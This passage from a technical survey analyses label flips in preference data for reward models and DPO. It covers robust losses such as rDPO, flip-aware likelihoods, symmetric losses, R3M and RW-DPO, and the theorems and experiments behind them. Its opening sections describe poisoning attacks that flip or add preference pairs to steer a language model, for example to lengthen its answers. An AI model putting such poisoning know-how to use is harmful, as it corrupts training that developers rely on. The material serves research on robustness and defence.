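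These results assume that the features are fixed, that the adversary can change label probabilities by any fraction, and that the developer minimises the expected loss. In real datasets, a label either flips or doesn't, so the adversary may miss the target slightly. Yang and colleagues show that no set of whole flips can reach some targets, and that deciding whether a target is reachable is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. These limits offer little protection in practice. In simulations by Kusaka and colleagues, with one label per pair and enough pairs, rounding to whole flips could leave an error of only about a tenth of the intended change in preferences.

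If one set of features can express everything that another can, an adversary needs at least as many flips to reach the same reward with the larger set, because more entries of c must match their target values. A model with more features isn't necessarily safer overall, though, because an adversary who wants to cause any large error, rather than a specific one, has more directions to choose from.

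Some real datasets have enough pairs per feature for an attacker to use fewer flips. Kusaka and colleagues started from an existing attack that flips 5% of labels to make a language model's answers longer, and used DPO to train models with 3,072 to 5,120 features. Their reduced attack used 20% to 30% fewer flips on HH-RLHF, which has 160,800 pairs, and 8% to 13% fewer on PKU-SafeRLHF, which has 73,907. It did not reduce the number of flips on a dataset with fewer training pairs than features. The reduced attack was also weaker in some cases. For the model with the largest reduction in flips, it increased answer length by 27%, compared with 55% for the original attack. The theory assumes fixed features, but this training changed the whole model.

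If training can change the features, the lower bound on the number of flips the adversary needs is smaller. In the worst case, the model could learn features in which only the target reward matters, so the adversary would need to get only one entry of c right. Kusaka and colleagues regard this case as overly conservative because actual training may never find such features.

An adversary who can't change existing labels may still be able to add new pairs. In *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025) study an adversary who knows the whole training setup and can construct answers with any desired feature difference. They prove that the attack can succeed with a number of added pairs proportional to the size of the clean dataset. For single answers and a target reward whose weight vector has length 1, their bound is about seven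 added pairs for every clean one.

This result shows only that this many pairs are enough for the adversary, although Yang and colleagues describe it as showing that the adversary needs that many. Nika and colleagues prove a lower bound for DPO, but it subtracts the size of the clean dataset, so for a large dataset it can be negative and rule nothing out. The bound is also proportional to the strength of an added penalty on moving away from the reference weights, and standard DPO doesn't include that penalty. It is still plausible that the number of pairs needed grows with the dataset, because each added pair exerts a limited pull on the weights, while the combined pull of the clean pairs grows with their number.

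## Can the bias be removed when the flip rate is known?

Uniform flips multiply the label-feature covariance c by 1 − 2ε on average. A developer who knows ε, as the designer of a randomized-response scheme does, can undo this shrinkage by dividing by the same factor. The correction makes the estimate noisier, and it doesn't fix changes in direction caused by content-dependent flips.

The available methods are easiest to compare through the margin z, the fitted reward of the recorded winner minus that of the recorded loser. The plain logistic loss for a pair is ℓ(z) = log(1 + e^(−z)). Swapping winner and loser changes the sign of z and raises the loss by exactly z:

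ℓ(−z) = ℓ(z) + z.

### Label smoothing shrinks the estimate again

Label smoothing treats each recorded label as partly wrong and mixes the losses for the two possible labels:

(1 − ε)ℓ(z) + εℓ(−z) = ℓ(z) + εz.

Chowdhury and colleagues attribute the DPO version of this method to a 2023 note by Eric Mitchell, who called it conservative DPO (cDPO). They add that *Secrets of RLHF* used the same loss to train reward models on noisy data and got better results than with the plain loss.

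The extra term εz penalises wide margins. Once a margin exceeds ln((1 − ε)/ε), which is 1.39 at a flip rate of 20%, training on the pair lowers its winner's reward. This can stop a large model from giving extreme rewards to fit a few flipped labels, but smoothing makes the bias worse. The label enters the plain loss through the term −z/2, which smoothing changes to −(1 − 2ε)z/2. This multiplies the recorded covariance by 1 − 2ε. The flips have already multiplied c by the same factor, so the smoothed fit targets (1 − 2ε)²c.

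Smoothing therefore has the same effect, on average, as flipping the labels a second time. In the two-feature example with 20% flips, smoothing at the correct rate reduces the logistic weight on quality from 1.05 to 0.59.

### The flip-aware likelihood

A developer can instead leave the labels alone and put the flips into the predicted probabilities. If the fitted reward implies that annotators choose the recorded winner with probability σ(z), the probability of seeing that record is

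(1 − ε)σ(z) + εσ(−z) = ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(z).

The loss is minus the logarithm of this probability. J. B. Copas applied the idea to logistic regression with misrecorded outcomes in 1988.

For a pair in which annotators prefer the first answer with probability p, the expected loss is lowest when the predicted probability that the first answer is recorded as preferred equals ε + (1 − 2ε)p. This happens when σ(fitted gap) = p, which the true weights θ* satisfy for every pair. The estimate therefore converges to θ* in both length and direction as the amount of data grows, provided that annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model, the assumed flip rate is correct and the features vary in enough directions. In the two-feature example, the better answer is recorded as preferred in 74% of comparisons. Solving 0.20 + 0.60σ(w) = 0.74 gives σ(w) = 0.90 and the true weight of 2.20.

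The value of this loss is biased, because its average over the flips differs from the loss on unflipped labels, but the weights that minimise it are not. Chowdhury and colleagues reject the loss because of the bias in its value.

The flip-aware loss also limits how strongly a single label can pull on the margin. At a flip rate of 20%, the pull never exceeds ⅓, whereas under the plain loss it can reach nearly 1. At a margin of −5, where a flip has become the more likely explanation for the label, the flip-aware pull is only 0.02. But the loss isn't convex, so the result of training can depend on where it starts. A model that begins confidently wrong about some kind of pair will learn little from the labels that contradict it.

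### The unbiased loss of robust DPO

Chowdhury and colleagues propose a third loss, which they call robust DPO (rDPO). They adapt it from a method for classification with noisy labels that Natarajan, Dhillon, Ravikumar and Tewari published in 2013. It subtracts the loss for the opposite label, where smoothing adds it:

L(z) = [(1 − ε)ℓ(z) − εℓ(−z)] / (1 − 2ε).

To see that flips leave its average unchanged, let v be the margin under the unflipped label. The recorded margin is v with probability 1 − ε and −v with probability ε, so the average of L is

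[(1 − ε)²ℓ(v) − ε(1 − ε)ℓ(−v) + ε(1 − ε)ℓ(−v) − ε²ℓ(v)] / (1 − 2ε).

The middle terms cancel, leaving [(1 − ε)² − ε²]ℓ(v)/(1 − 2ε), which equals ℓ(v) because (1 − ε)² − ε² = 1 − 2ε. The proof uses no property of ℓ, so the same construction works for other losses. Chowdhury and colleagues extend it to squared and hinge losses and to rankings of more than two answers.

For the logistic loss, substituting ℓ(−z) = ℓ(z) + z gives a simpler form:

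L(z) = ℓ(z) − εz/(1 − 2ε).

Adding the new term to the −z/2 already in ℓ gives −z/(2(1 − 2ε)), so in a linear model rDPO is ordinary logistic regression with the recorded covariance divided by 1 − 2ε. Zhou and colleagues derive the same loss from randomized response, where statisticians shift and scale each answer to make the average unbiased. With labels of +1 and −1, only the scaling is needed. At a flip rate of 20%, each label counts as +1.67 or −1.67.

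With unlimited data and 20% flips, the methods give these weights in two of the earlier examples:

| Method | Weight on quality (true value 2.20) | Weights on friendliness and accuracy (true values 1.00 and 4.60) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain logistic loss | 1.05 | 0.57 and 1.35 |
| Label smoothing | 0.59 | 0.34 and 0.74 |
| Flip-aware likelihood | 2.20 | 1.00 and 4.60 |
| rDPO loss | 2.20 | 1.00 and 4.60 |

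The last column shows that using the correct flip rate also removes the change in direction that uniform flips cause in a logistic estimate. The rDPO loss doesn't need the Bradley-Terry model to hold. It recovers the logistic fit that unflipped labels would have given, even if that fit is poor.

### A wrong direction and a missing minimum

Dividing c by a constant doesn't change its direction. In the earlier example, where 40% of labels flip when the better answer is shorter and none flip otherwise, the covariance-based estimate is (0.48, 0.32). Correcting for the mean flip rate of 20% gives (0.80, 0.53). This restores the correct quality weight but increases the unwanted length weight, and the estimate is still 34 degrees from the true direction.

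The correction makes the logistic estimate worse. When the better answer is longer, it wins in 90% of the records, but uniform flips at 20% can produce at most 80%. The rDPO loss therefore keeps falling as the fitted gap for those pairs grows, while the gap for the other pairs settles at 0.55. Both weights grow without limit, and the direction approaches 45 degrees, up from 37 degrees before the correction. The flip-aware likelihood gives the same result. A developer who knew ε(x) for each pair could divide each label by its own 1 − 2ε(x) and recover c on average, but knowing only the mean rate isn't enough.

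The minimum can also disappear when flips really are uniform, because the term −εz/(1 − 2ε) decreases without bound as z grows. If some weights rank every pair as recorded (the data are separable), scaling those weights up sends the rDPO loss to minus infinity. The plain loss has no finite minimizer on separable data either, but it levels off at zero, so its gradient fades. Under rDPO, the gradient of each pair's loss with respect to z has magnitude at least ε/(1 − 2ε), however well the model already ranks the pair. This lower bound is ⅓ at a flip rate of 20% and 2 at 40%.

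This can happen even when the data aren't separable. In the dataset of friendliness and accuracy pairs, the more accurate answer wins in 79.4% of the records on average after labels are flipped at a 20% rate. If chance pushes its share to 80% or more, no finite accuracy weight minimises the loss. With 1,000 accuracy pairs, this happens in about a third of datasets. Chowdhury and colleagues rule this out in their theory by limiting the length of the weight vector.

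### The price in comparisons

Scaling up the labels also scales up their random error. Chowdhury and colleagues point out that the loss without the division by 1 − 2ε has the same minimum and a bounded variance. But leaving out the division shrinks the signal along with the error, so the ratio of signal to error doesn't improve.

Suppose annotators prefer an answer with probability p and it wins a fraction q of the records. Estimating p means subtracting ε from the observed fraction and dividing by 1 − 2ε, which multiplies the variance by 1/(1 − 2ε)². To match the precision of unflipped labels, a developer needs more comparisons by a factor of

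q(1 − q) / [(1 − 2ε)² p(1 − p)].

| Flip rate | Even split | 90% prefer one answer | 99% prefer one answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.6 | 2.6 | 15 |
| 20% | 2.8 | 5.9 | 46 |
| 30% | 6.3 | 16 | 134 |
| 40% | 25 | 68 | 607 |

For an even split, the factor is 1/(1 − 2ε)², the same as for determining the direction of a covariance-based estimate. The factor is much larger for clear preferences, because a 1% dissent rate is hard to measure when flips add about 20 percentage points of false dissent.

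No method can avoid the factor of 1/(1 − 2ε)² in the number of votes needed. If two possible rewards imply win rates that differ by δ, the win rates recorded after flipping differ by only (1 − 2ε)δ, and the number of votes needed to tell two win rates apart grows as one over the square of their difference.

### What the rDPO theorem guarantees

Chowdhury and colleagues bound the error of the rDPO weights under several assumptions. Flips are uniform and the learner knows the rate. The policy's log-probabilities are linear in d features, up to a normalising term. The features have bounded length, and no weight vector is longer than B. With high probability, the distance between the estimated and true weights is then at most of order

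√(d/n) / (γβ(1 − 2ε)) + B√λ.

The slope γ and the weighted distance are defined as in the previous section, except that the distance now adds a small constant λ to the variance in every direction. As before, β is DPO's penalty strength.

To bound the trained policy's loss, they assume that the reference model's answers vary in every feature direction. The reward that the policy loses compared with the best policy is then at most the weight error times r_max√(κ/2), where r_max is the largest possible reward. The factor κ measures coverage, and is the largest ratio, over directions and policies, of the feature variation in a policy's answers to that in the reference model's.

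Chowdhury and colleagues' abstract gives the rate as √(d/n)/(1 − 2ε), but Zhou and colleagues report that the policy guarantee shrinks only as n^(−1/4) in the general case. Chowdhury and colleagues' policy theorem supports the slower rate. It requires λ to be at least of order √(d/n), up to a logarithm, so the term B√λ is of order (d/n)^(1/4). Halving an error of that size takes 16 times as many pairs, compared with 4 times for an error of order √(d/n). The B√λ term doesn't contain the flip rate, so flips don't multiply the whole bound by 1/(1 − 2ε).

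Chowdhury and colleagues drop the slow term when the sample covariance matrix is invertible, but invertibility isn't enough for their theorem, because λ must cover the difference between the sample covariance and the true one. The term can be dropped once that difference is smaller than the features' variance in their least varied direction. If feature vectors have length at most 1, that variance is at most 1/d, so the argument requires on the order of d³ pairs, or about a million for 100 features. Zhou and colleagues later proved a rate of order 1/√n for the same estimator, so the slow rate comes from the proof, not the method.

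Chowdhury and colleagues also conclude that rDPO needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many samples as DPO needs with clean labels. This ratio compares two upper bounds. Both bounds use the smallest slope γ for every pair, so the ratio leaves out the extra samples needed when preferences are clear.

### What a wrong rate does

Outside privacy schemes, the developer has to guess ε. Suppose the true rate is ε and the developer assumes ε'. The rDPO loss then divides the recorded covariance by 1 − 2ε', so on average the fit uses c multiplied by (1 − 2ε)/(1 − 2ε'). A plain fit would see the same value at a flip rate of

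(ε − ε') / (1 − 2ε').

If the developer assumes 10% when the truth is 20%, the effective rate is 0.1/0.8, or 12.5%. Halving the error in the assumed rate removes less than half of the flips' effective rate. In the two-feature example with 20% flips, the quality weight depends on the assumed rate as follows:

| Assumed rate | Effective flip rate left | Quality weight (true value 2.20) |
|---|---|---|
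| 0% | 20% | 1.05 |
| 10% | 12.5% | 1.39 |
| 15% | 7.1% | 1.68 |
| 20% | 0% | 2.20 |
| 25% | −10% | 3.89 |
| 26% or more | −12.5% or lower | no finite value |

When the effective rate is below zero, the correction makes annotators look more consistent than they are. Overestimating the flip rate is riskier than underestimating it. Assuming a rate five points too low reduces the weight by about a quarter, while assuming one five points too high raises it by more than three quarters. At 26%, the assumed flips account for every recorded win of the worse answer, so the fit implies that annotators never disagree.

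When the assumed flip rate is wrong, the covariance-based estimate changes only in length, but the logistic estimate can also change direction, because clear preferences reach the limit first. In the dataset of friendliness and accuracy pairs, assuming 21% instead of 20% raises the friendliness weight only from 1.00 to 1.04 but makes the accuracy weight infinite.

### The flip-aware likelihood returns in 2026

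Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, published a loss in July 2026 that they apply both to reward models and to DPO:

−log[(e^z + a) / (e^z + 1)], where a = ε/(1 − ε).

Multiplying the fraction by 1 − ε gives (1 − ε)σ(z) + εσ(−z), the probability of the recorded label under uniform flips. Their loss is therefore the flip-aware likelihood up to a constant. It is unbiased in a different sense from rDPO, because when the loss is averaged over the data, the reward that minimises it is correct but its value is not. They also test multiplying the loss by (1 + √a)/(1 − √a), which restores the maximum size of any pair's gradient with respect to z to 1.

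They tested these losses on HH-RLHF's helpfulness data and on TL;DR, with 0%, 20% or 40% of the labels flipped in addition to any errors already there. To test a reward model, they had a language model write 20 answers, picked the one with the highest reward, and compared it with the model's default answer. To test direct training, they compared the trained policy's answers with those of the model before preference training. GPT-5 judged all the comparisons. The win rates for Llama-3.2-3B, in percent, were:

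| Training method | HH-RLHF: 0%, 20%, 40% flips | TL;DR: 0%, 20%, 40% flips |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model, plain loss | 80.0, 78.3, 69.7 | 79.4, 76.4, 69.1 |
| Reward model, label smoothing | 80.7, 76.1, 70.1 | 80.8, 76.5, 69.9 |
| Reward model, rDPO's correction | 79.9, 78.3, 72.4 | 77.3, 77.7, 68.6 |
| Reward model, flip-aware | 81.4, 78.9, 72.6 | 82.8, 83.2, 77.5 |
| DPO | 85.4, 80.4, 69.8 | 72.2, 64.6, 56.1 |
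| DPO with label smoothing | 85.3, 80.2, 70.9 | 69.6, 61.0, 57.0 |
| rDPO | 88.0, 89.3, 84.4 | 85.9, 83.5, 77.3 |
| DPO, flip-aware | 90.8, 90.4, 85.6 | 86.3, 85.3, 77.2 |

Smoothing barely improves the win rate, which fits the theory. For reward models, rDPO's correction also helps little, while the flip-aware loss gains about eight points on TL;DR when 40% of labels are flipped. In direct training, both corrections beat DPO by a wide margin and perform about equally well. The gap between them was larger with a smaller model, Qwen-3-1.7B, where the flip-aware loss averaged 79.4% over the six settings and rDPO averaged 74.5%.

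Removing bias probably doesn't explain the whole gain. On TL;DR with no added flips, the flip-aware loss beats DPO by 14 points, but so does IPO, which scored 86.5%. IPO is a variant of DPO that uses a squared loss and no flip rate, so DPO's logistic loss seems to have suited this task badly for some reason other than the bias. Wang and colleagues also tuned a, along with the settings of the competing methods, so these results don't test a correction at a known rate. They give no margins of error for the main results.

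Wang and colleagues prove that their loss still has an unbiased solution when the assumed flip rate is too high, and they recommend setting that rate high enough to cover any likely noise. The proof assumes that the true preference in every pair is certain, which makes the correct reward gap infinite. An overestimated rate also produces an infinite gap, so it gives the right answer. If only 90% of annotators prefer one answer, the correct gap is finite, and the infinite gap is the overshoot in the last row of the table of assumed rates. The fitted gap still has the right sign, but its size no longer shows how strong the preference is.

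The claim also extends to flip rates that vary between pairs, as long as the assumed rate is at least as high as the highest true one. It again requires preferences to be certain and the model to be flexible enough to fit every pair separately. A linear reward can't do that, so its weights can still shift towards the wrong features.

### Losses that need no flip rate

If only the ranking of answers matters, a developer can avoid the flip rate altogether. A loss is symmetric if its values for the two possible labels always add up to the same constant, ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z) = K. The logistic loss isn't symmetric, but the sigmoid loss, 1/(1 + e^z), is. Under uniform flips, the average of a symmetric loss for a pair with unflipped margin v is

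(1 − ε)ℓ(v) + εℓ(−v) = (1 − 2ε)ℓ(v) + εK.

When the flip rate is below one half, flipping labels shrinks every difference in loss between reward models by the same factor, so the model that is best on flipped labels is also best on unflipped ones.

*On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses this property in a variant of DPO called SymPO. The paper proves that minimising common symmetric losses ranks all answers correctly, and that a policy trained on such a ranking earns more true reward than the reference model. The proof assumes unlimited data, a reward that can be any function, and comparisons that cover every pair of answers. It doesn't quantify the improvement or cover content-dependent flips.

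A symmetric loss discards the strength of preferences. The sigmoid loss, for example, is lowest at an infinite reward gap whether 60% or 99% of annotators prefer the better answer. In a linear model, the unhinged loss, 1 − z, has an average of 1 − θ·c, so when the length of θ is limited, the best weights point along c. As a result, the unhinged loss doesn't correct for overlapping features, and neither does a strongly regularised logistic fit.

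Nishimori and colleagues first tested reward models on pairs of handwritten digits, where the larger digit has the higher reward. With 20% of labels flipped, the model trained with the logistic loss ranked 73.9% of test pairs correctly, and the model trained with the sigmoid loss ranked 85.6% correctly. With 40% flipped, the figures were 58.3% and 68.8%. They then trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on 20,000 pairs from HH-RLHF or UltraFeedback and used GPT-4o-mini to compare the trained model's answers with reference answers. With 40% of the UltraFeedback labels flipped, the win rate was 60.7% for the sigmoid loss, 55.5% for DPO and 55.2% for rDPO. Even with no added flips, the sigmoid loss had a higher win rate than DPO, at 63.3% compared with 60.3%.

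Nishimori and colleagues gave rDPO the exact rate of the added flips, but it did no better than DPO on either dataset. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, rDPO beat DPO by nearly 15 points on HH-RLHF at the same 40% rate. rDPO also beat DPO at 40% flips when Chowdhury and colleagues trained GPT-2 to write positive film reviews. A sentiment classifier supplied both the labels and the final score, which averaged 0.99 for rDPO and 0.88 for DPO. The experiments differ in models, tuning and judges, and no one has isolated the cause of the disagreement.

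A result from Zhou and colleagues suggests that rDPO can raise win rates for reasons other than removing bias. They flipped about 27% of the labels in a small set of 1,697 comparisons about financial choices, which originally had no flips, and trained a policy on them with rDPO. It did better than one trained with DPO on the original labels. Flipping labels and then correcting for the flips adds no information about preferences, so they suspect that the noise acts as regularisation.

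The flip-aware and symmetric approaches become similar when the assumed flip rate is high. As the assumed rate ε approaches one half, the flip-aware loss becomes a constant plus 2(1 − 2ε) times the sigmoid loss. Wang and colleagues' rescaled version offsets this shrinking factor. On HH-RLHF, it did best when they assumed a high rate, regardless of how many flips they added. In that range, it works much like a symmetric loss, and the exact rate matters little because the method no longer estimates the size of the reward.

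## Can the flip rate or the flipped pairs be found from the data?

Outside a privacy scheme, a developer who wants to correct for flips must estimate the flip rate or look for the flipped pairs. The developer can estimate a uniform flip rate from the recorded labels if some preferences are very clear and annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model. Finding individual flips is much harder, and it may be impossible from the labels alone if flips depend on content.

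### Separating the flip rate from the reward scale

With uniform flips, the record favours the first answer with probability ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(gap). Near a tie, σ(gap) is about ½ + gap/4, so the probability is about

½ + (1 − 2ε) × gap/4.

When two responses have a small reward gap, the probability that the better one is labeled as preferred depends approximately on the gap multiplied by 1 − 2ε, where ε is the flip rate, so frequent flips look the same as weak preferences. When the gap is large, this probability levels off at 1 − ε whatever the reward's scale, so the flip rate can be estimated from that level.

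Suppose the answers in each pair differ in a single feature, by varying amounts. The table compares two explanations of the same records: a weight of 1.0 with 20% flips, and a weight of 0.6 with no flips.

| Feature difference | Recorded wins, weight 1.0 and 20% flips | Recorded wins, weight 0.6 and no flips |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 57.3% | 57.4% |
| 1 | 63.9% | 64.6% |
| 2 | 72.8% | 76.9% |
| 4 | 78.9% | 91.7% |
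| 6 | 79.9% | 97.3% |

Telling the explanations apart would take about a million comparisons at a difference of 0.5 and about 40 at a difference of 4.

The developer also needs a model that links the gaps of different pairs. In the two-feature example with 20% flips, every pair has the same gap and the better answer wins in 74% of the records. As in the earlier table of assumed rates, each flip rate below 26% fits these records perfectly when combined with its own quality weight, so the records can't determine the flip rate. A reward that can set every gap freely has this problem on any dataset.

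Comparisons among three answers are enough to find the flip rate. Suppose A beats B in 74% of the records, B beats C in 74%, and A beats C in 79.3%. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the reward gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C must equal the gap between A and C. After correcting for flips, this holds only at a flip rate of 20%.

This reasoning depends on the exact shape of the Bradley-Terry curve. If the win probability levels off below 1 at large reward gaps for some reason other than flips, the estimated flip rate will include that effect. For example, if a fifth of annotators want the opposite of what the rest want, the first answer wins with probability 0.8σ(gap) + 0.2σ(−gap), which is also the formula for 20% flips, even though every annotator voted sincerely.

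### Estimating the rate from expert judgements

*Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery* estimates a flip rate from votes by materials scientists, who compared crystals by the flatness of their electronic bands. Most of the 2,953 comparisons had only one vote. The researchers first trained a neural network to learn a reward from four fifths of the comparisons. They then kept the network unchanged and found the reward scale and flip rate that best fit the votes on the remaining fifth. They repeated this with each fifth held out in turn. Estimating the rate from the training votes would have made it too low, because the network fit those votes almost perfectly, including any flips.

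To test the estimator, the researchers took 2,714 comparisons labelled by a computed flatness score and reversed 0%, 5%, 10% or 20% of the labels at random. When they measured the reward gap with a noisy approximation that is common for generative models of this type, the estimator overstated the flip rate by 18 to 21 percentage points at every level. It therefore put the flip rate at about a fifth even when no labels were flipped. The study's own estimates instead use the exact difference between the two fitted rewards. The test is still easier than real preference data, because the computed score is always consistent and the added flips are the only source of disagreement.

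The estimated flip rate for the experts' votes was about 5%, but 21% of the votes disagreed with the flatness score. To find out why, the researchers had ten experts judge the same 200 pairs. If two experts disagree with the score independently, at rates e₁ and e₂, they should disagree with each other on a fraction e₁(1 − e₂) + e₂(1 − e₁) of the pairs. The actual disagreement was lower for 44 of the 45 pairings of experts, so the experts tended to disagree with the score on the same pairs.

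Shared difficulty could also make experts disagree less often than the formula predicts. If two experts each err 40% of the time on the hard half of the comparisons and never on the easy half, the formula predicts 32% disagreement, but they disagree only 24% of the time. The researchers therefore also accounted for difficulty, and concluded that the experts share a criterion that the score lacks.

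When raters depart from a simple score in the same way, the cause may be expertise, as with materials scientists, or a shared bias toward longer answers, as with people rating chatbot answers. The estimated flip rate doesn't distinguish the two, because it includes only errors that the reward model can't predict from the content. A dataset with an estimated flip rate of 5% can therefore have many more than 5% of its labels wrong.

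### Repeated labels and annotator identities

Collecting several votes on the same pair doesn't separate flips from sincere dissent. If each vote has its own chance of flipping, more votes give a more precise estimate of the recorded win rate, but many combinations of flip rate and preference can still produce that win rate. Repeated votes do limit how high the flip rate could be. If a pair's true recorded win rate is 97%, a uniform flip rate can't be above 3%.

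Annotator identities add more information because some people flip more labels than others. Crowd-BT (2013) gives each annotator a separate flip rate. If annotators see the same mix of pairs, the label-feature covariance for an annotator with flip rate ε averages (1 − 2ε)c. Suppose the quality entry is 0.64 for one annotator and 0.32 for another. These values fit flip rates of 10% and 30% with an unflipped entry of 0.80, but they also fit rates of 0% and 25% with an unflipped entry of 0.64. Identities can therefore be used to estimate relative reliability, but the absolute flip rates still have to come from the plateau or from questions with known answers.

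If the data show who cast each vote, we can also distinguish a minority with opposite tastes from random flips, because the minority's votes are consistently reversed while random flips are spread across everyone's votes.

*Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) models reliability differently. An annotator prefers the first answer with probability σ(ρ × gap), where ρ is 1 for a reliable annotator, 0 for one who clicks at random and −1 for one who systematically chooses the worse answer. An annotator with a small positive ρ still gets very clear pairs right, whereas one who misclicks 20% of the time gets a fifth of them wrong. Only the product of ρ and the gap affects the votes, so the paper fixes the spread of the rewards by convention.

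The algorithm alternates between estimating each annotator's reliability and updating the rewards. It estimates reliability from how far an annotator's chosen answers outscore their rejected ones under the current rewards. It then updates the rewards with a weighted least-squares fit that gives unreliable annotators less influence. Each round increases the likelihood, but the algorithm can stop at a solution that isn't the best. The main theorem bounds the error within each round, not the distance from the true rewards. It also assumes rewards between −0.1 and 0.1, where even a reliable annotator would prefer the best answer to the worst only 55% of the time.

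Shejole and colleagues tested the method on 250,249 judgements about which of two faces is older. It ordered 79.21% of pairs correctly, compared with 79.01% for an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit. The dataset's creators had already removed workers who failed test questions, which left little room for improvement. When Shejole and colleagues added simulated spammers, up to 44% of all workers, the ordinary fit became much worse, while the methods that model reliability declined less. On a smaller dataset about reading difficulty, Crowd-BT was the most accurate at 70.0%, compared with 69.6% for the new method and 68.0% for the ordinary fit.

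These models assume that annotators make errors independently. If most annotators favour long answers, the few who don't will look unreliable, and their votes will count for less.

### What a single label can reveal

Suppose a developer knows the true reward and wants to know whether one particular label has flipped. Luo and colleagues calculate how often the best possible test is wrong when a flip is as likely as not. The test calls a label flipped if it contradicts the reward, and its error probability is

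1 / (1 + e^|gap|).

This is the probability that an annotator sincerely prefers the worse answer. At a gap of 2.2, it is 0.10.

Flips are usually less common than that, so a contradicting label is weaker evidence of a flip. In the two-feature example with 10% flips, 18 of every 100 records favour the worse answer, and only nine of those are flips. Reversing all 18 would correct nine labels and corrupt the other nine.

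Let p be the probability that an annotator prefers the better answer. A contradicting label is more likely to be a flip than a sincere vote only if εp is larger than (1 − ε)(1 − p), or equivalently if

gap > ln((1 − ε)/ε).

This threshold equals the upper limit that flips put on the best fitted gap, which is 2.20 at a flip rate of 10%. The rarer flips are, the clearer a preference has to be before a label that contradicts it is probably flipped.

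Finding every flip requires extremely clear preferences. If n pairs all have the same gap and each has even odds of being flipped, the test makes about n × e^(−gap) mistakes. The expected number of mistakes is below one only if the gap exceeds ln n, which is 9.2 for 10,000 pairs. At that gap, only one annotator in 10,000 would choose the worse answer. Luo and colleagues prove that finding every flip becomes almost certain in a large dataset if every gap exceeds ln n by a fixed percentage. If a fixed share of pairs has gaps below a fixed limit, the chance of finding every flip falls to zero as the dataset grows.

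A developer can learn the reward without finding every flip. If every label is equally likely to be flipped, the flip-aware likelihood recovers the true weights using the overall flip rate. Flips on clear pairs affect a logistic fit the most, and they are also the easiest to detect.

### R3M limits the pull of each pair

Several methods fit the reward and flag suspicious labels at the same time. As before, z is the margin, the fitted reward of the recorded winner minus that of the recorded loser.

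Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, add a shift δ to each margin, so that the recorded label has probability σ(z + δ). A large shift means that something other than the reward produced the label. Their method, R3M, adds a penalty of λ per unit of shift, so that most shifts stay at zero. For a fixed reward, the best shift is

δ = max(ln(1/λ − 1) − z, 0).

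The reward then takes an ordinary gradient step with the shifts held fixed, and the two steps alternate.

R3M's shift raises every margin below ln(1/λ − 1) to that value, where a pair's pull on the reward is λ. This caps each pair's pull at λ, while under the plain logistic loss it can approach 1. But the pull stays at λ however strongly the label contradicts the reward, and the cap also applies to sincere votes for the worse answer. In the two-feature example with λ = 0.3, R3M gives a quality weight of 3.37 when there are no flips, well above the true 2.20. With 20% flips it gives 2.14, which is nearly right. The best λ therefore depends on the flip rate, which is unknown.

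Bukharin and colleagues bound the average squared error of the fitted reward gaps by a constant times (s + d)/n, where s is the number of corrupted labels, d is the number of reward values to estimate, and n is the total number of labels. As the dataset grows, the bound goes to zero only if the share of corrupted labels, s/n, also goes to zero, so it stays above zero if annotators keep flipping 10% of labels.

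The theorem also doesn't show that the shifts help. It uses a penalty of 1/n relative to the average loss, which corresponds to λ = 1 in the formula above. Every shift is then zero, because ln(1/1 − 1) is minus infinity, and R3M reduces to logistic regression with a limit on the rewards. For such a fit under adversarial flips, the square of the bound √α/γ derived earlier depends on the share of corrupted labels in the same way as the theorem's bound. R3M may work better with a smaller λ, but the theorem doesn't cover that case.

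### FA-DPO predicts the flip rate

FA-DPO, Xu and colleagues' method in which the flip rate varies between pairs, predicts ε(x) by logistic regression and uses the prediction in the flip-aware likelihood. Besides the length features described earlier, the regression uses the average and absolute difference of the two answers' log-probabilities under the policy, and the same two quantities for their implicit rewards. The flip model is first fitted using a partly trained policy, and training then alternates between the two.

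Xu and colleagues prove that if the flip rates are correct, the corrected loss has the same best reward or policy as the loss on clean labels. They also prove that if the policy's preference probabilities are correct, the parameters of the flip model converge quickly to their best values. Neither result covers training that starts with both the flip rates and the preference probabilities wrong.

With 20% of labels flipped in the HH_Golden preference dataset, giving the flip model a head start in training raised accuracy on clean test pairs from 77–85% to 97–99%.

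FA-DPO also needs a flip model that matches how the labels were flipped. Its length inputs don't indicate which answer is shorter, so the model cannot represent labels that flip when the better answer is shorter.

### RW-DPO gives each pair a reliability weight

Luo and colleagues' method, RW-DPO, gives each pair its own weight w, the probability that the recorded label matches the annotator's choice. The recorded label has probability wσ(z) + (1 − w)σ(−z). If the weights could take any value without penalty, almost any reward could fit the labels if those that disagree with it were treated as flips. RW-DPO therefore adds a penalty that is zero at w = 1 and rises as w falls. The penalty levels off before w reaches 0, so reversing a label completely incurs only a finite penalty.

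The method works as follows:

1. Fit DPO as if every label were correct.
2. Compute each pair's margin and divide it by a robust measure of the margins' spread.
3. Keep w = 1 for pairs whose standardised margin is above a cutoff −c, and lower w for the rest.
4. Refit the policy with these weights, then return to step 2.

As in FA-DPO, a pair that is more likely flipped than not (w below ½) pushes the policy towards the recorded loser. Luo and colleagues set c to 1 in one of their settings. If the margins stayed fixed, repeated updates would then leave pairs with margins between −1 and −1.87 with a partial weight and completely reverse pairs with margins below −1.87.

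Unlike R3M's theorem, the theorems for RW-DPO allow a fixed share of flipped labels, and the flips can depend on the content in any way. As the dataset grows, the estimated direction converges to the true one and the share of flips that the method misses goes to zero. But the theorems assume that the initial DPO fit already converges to the true direction. They also assume that the reward gaps grow faster than ln n, so annotators become almost perfectly consistent.

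These conditions limit what the theorems establish about correcting bias. The bound on the direction error grows by a factor of at least 3.4 with each pass, so Luo and colleagues prove that RW-DPO preserves a good direction, not that it improves one. They expect, but don't prove, that plain DPO provides a suitable starting point when flips are uniform and the features are rotationally symmetric. In that case the flips don't bias the direction anyway, and RW-DPO's benefit is that it identifies flipped pairs and, under further conditions, recovers the reward's scale.

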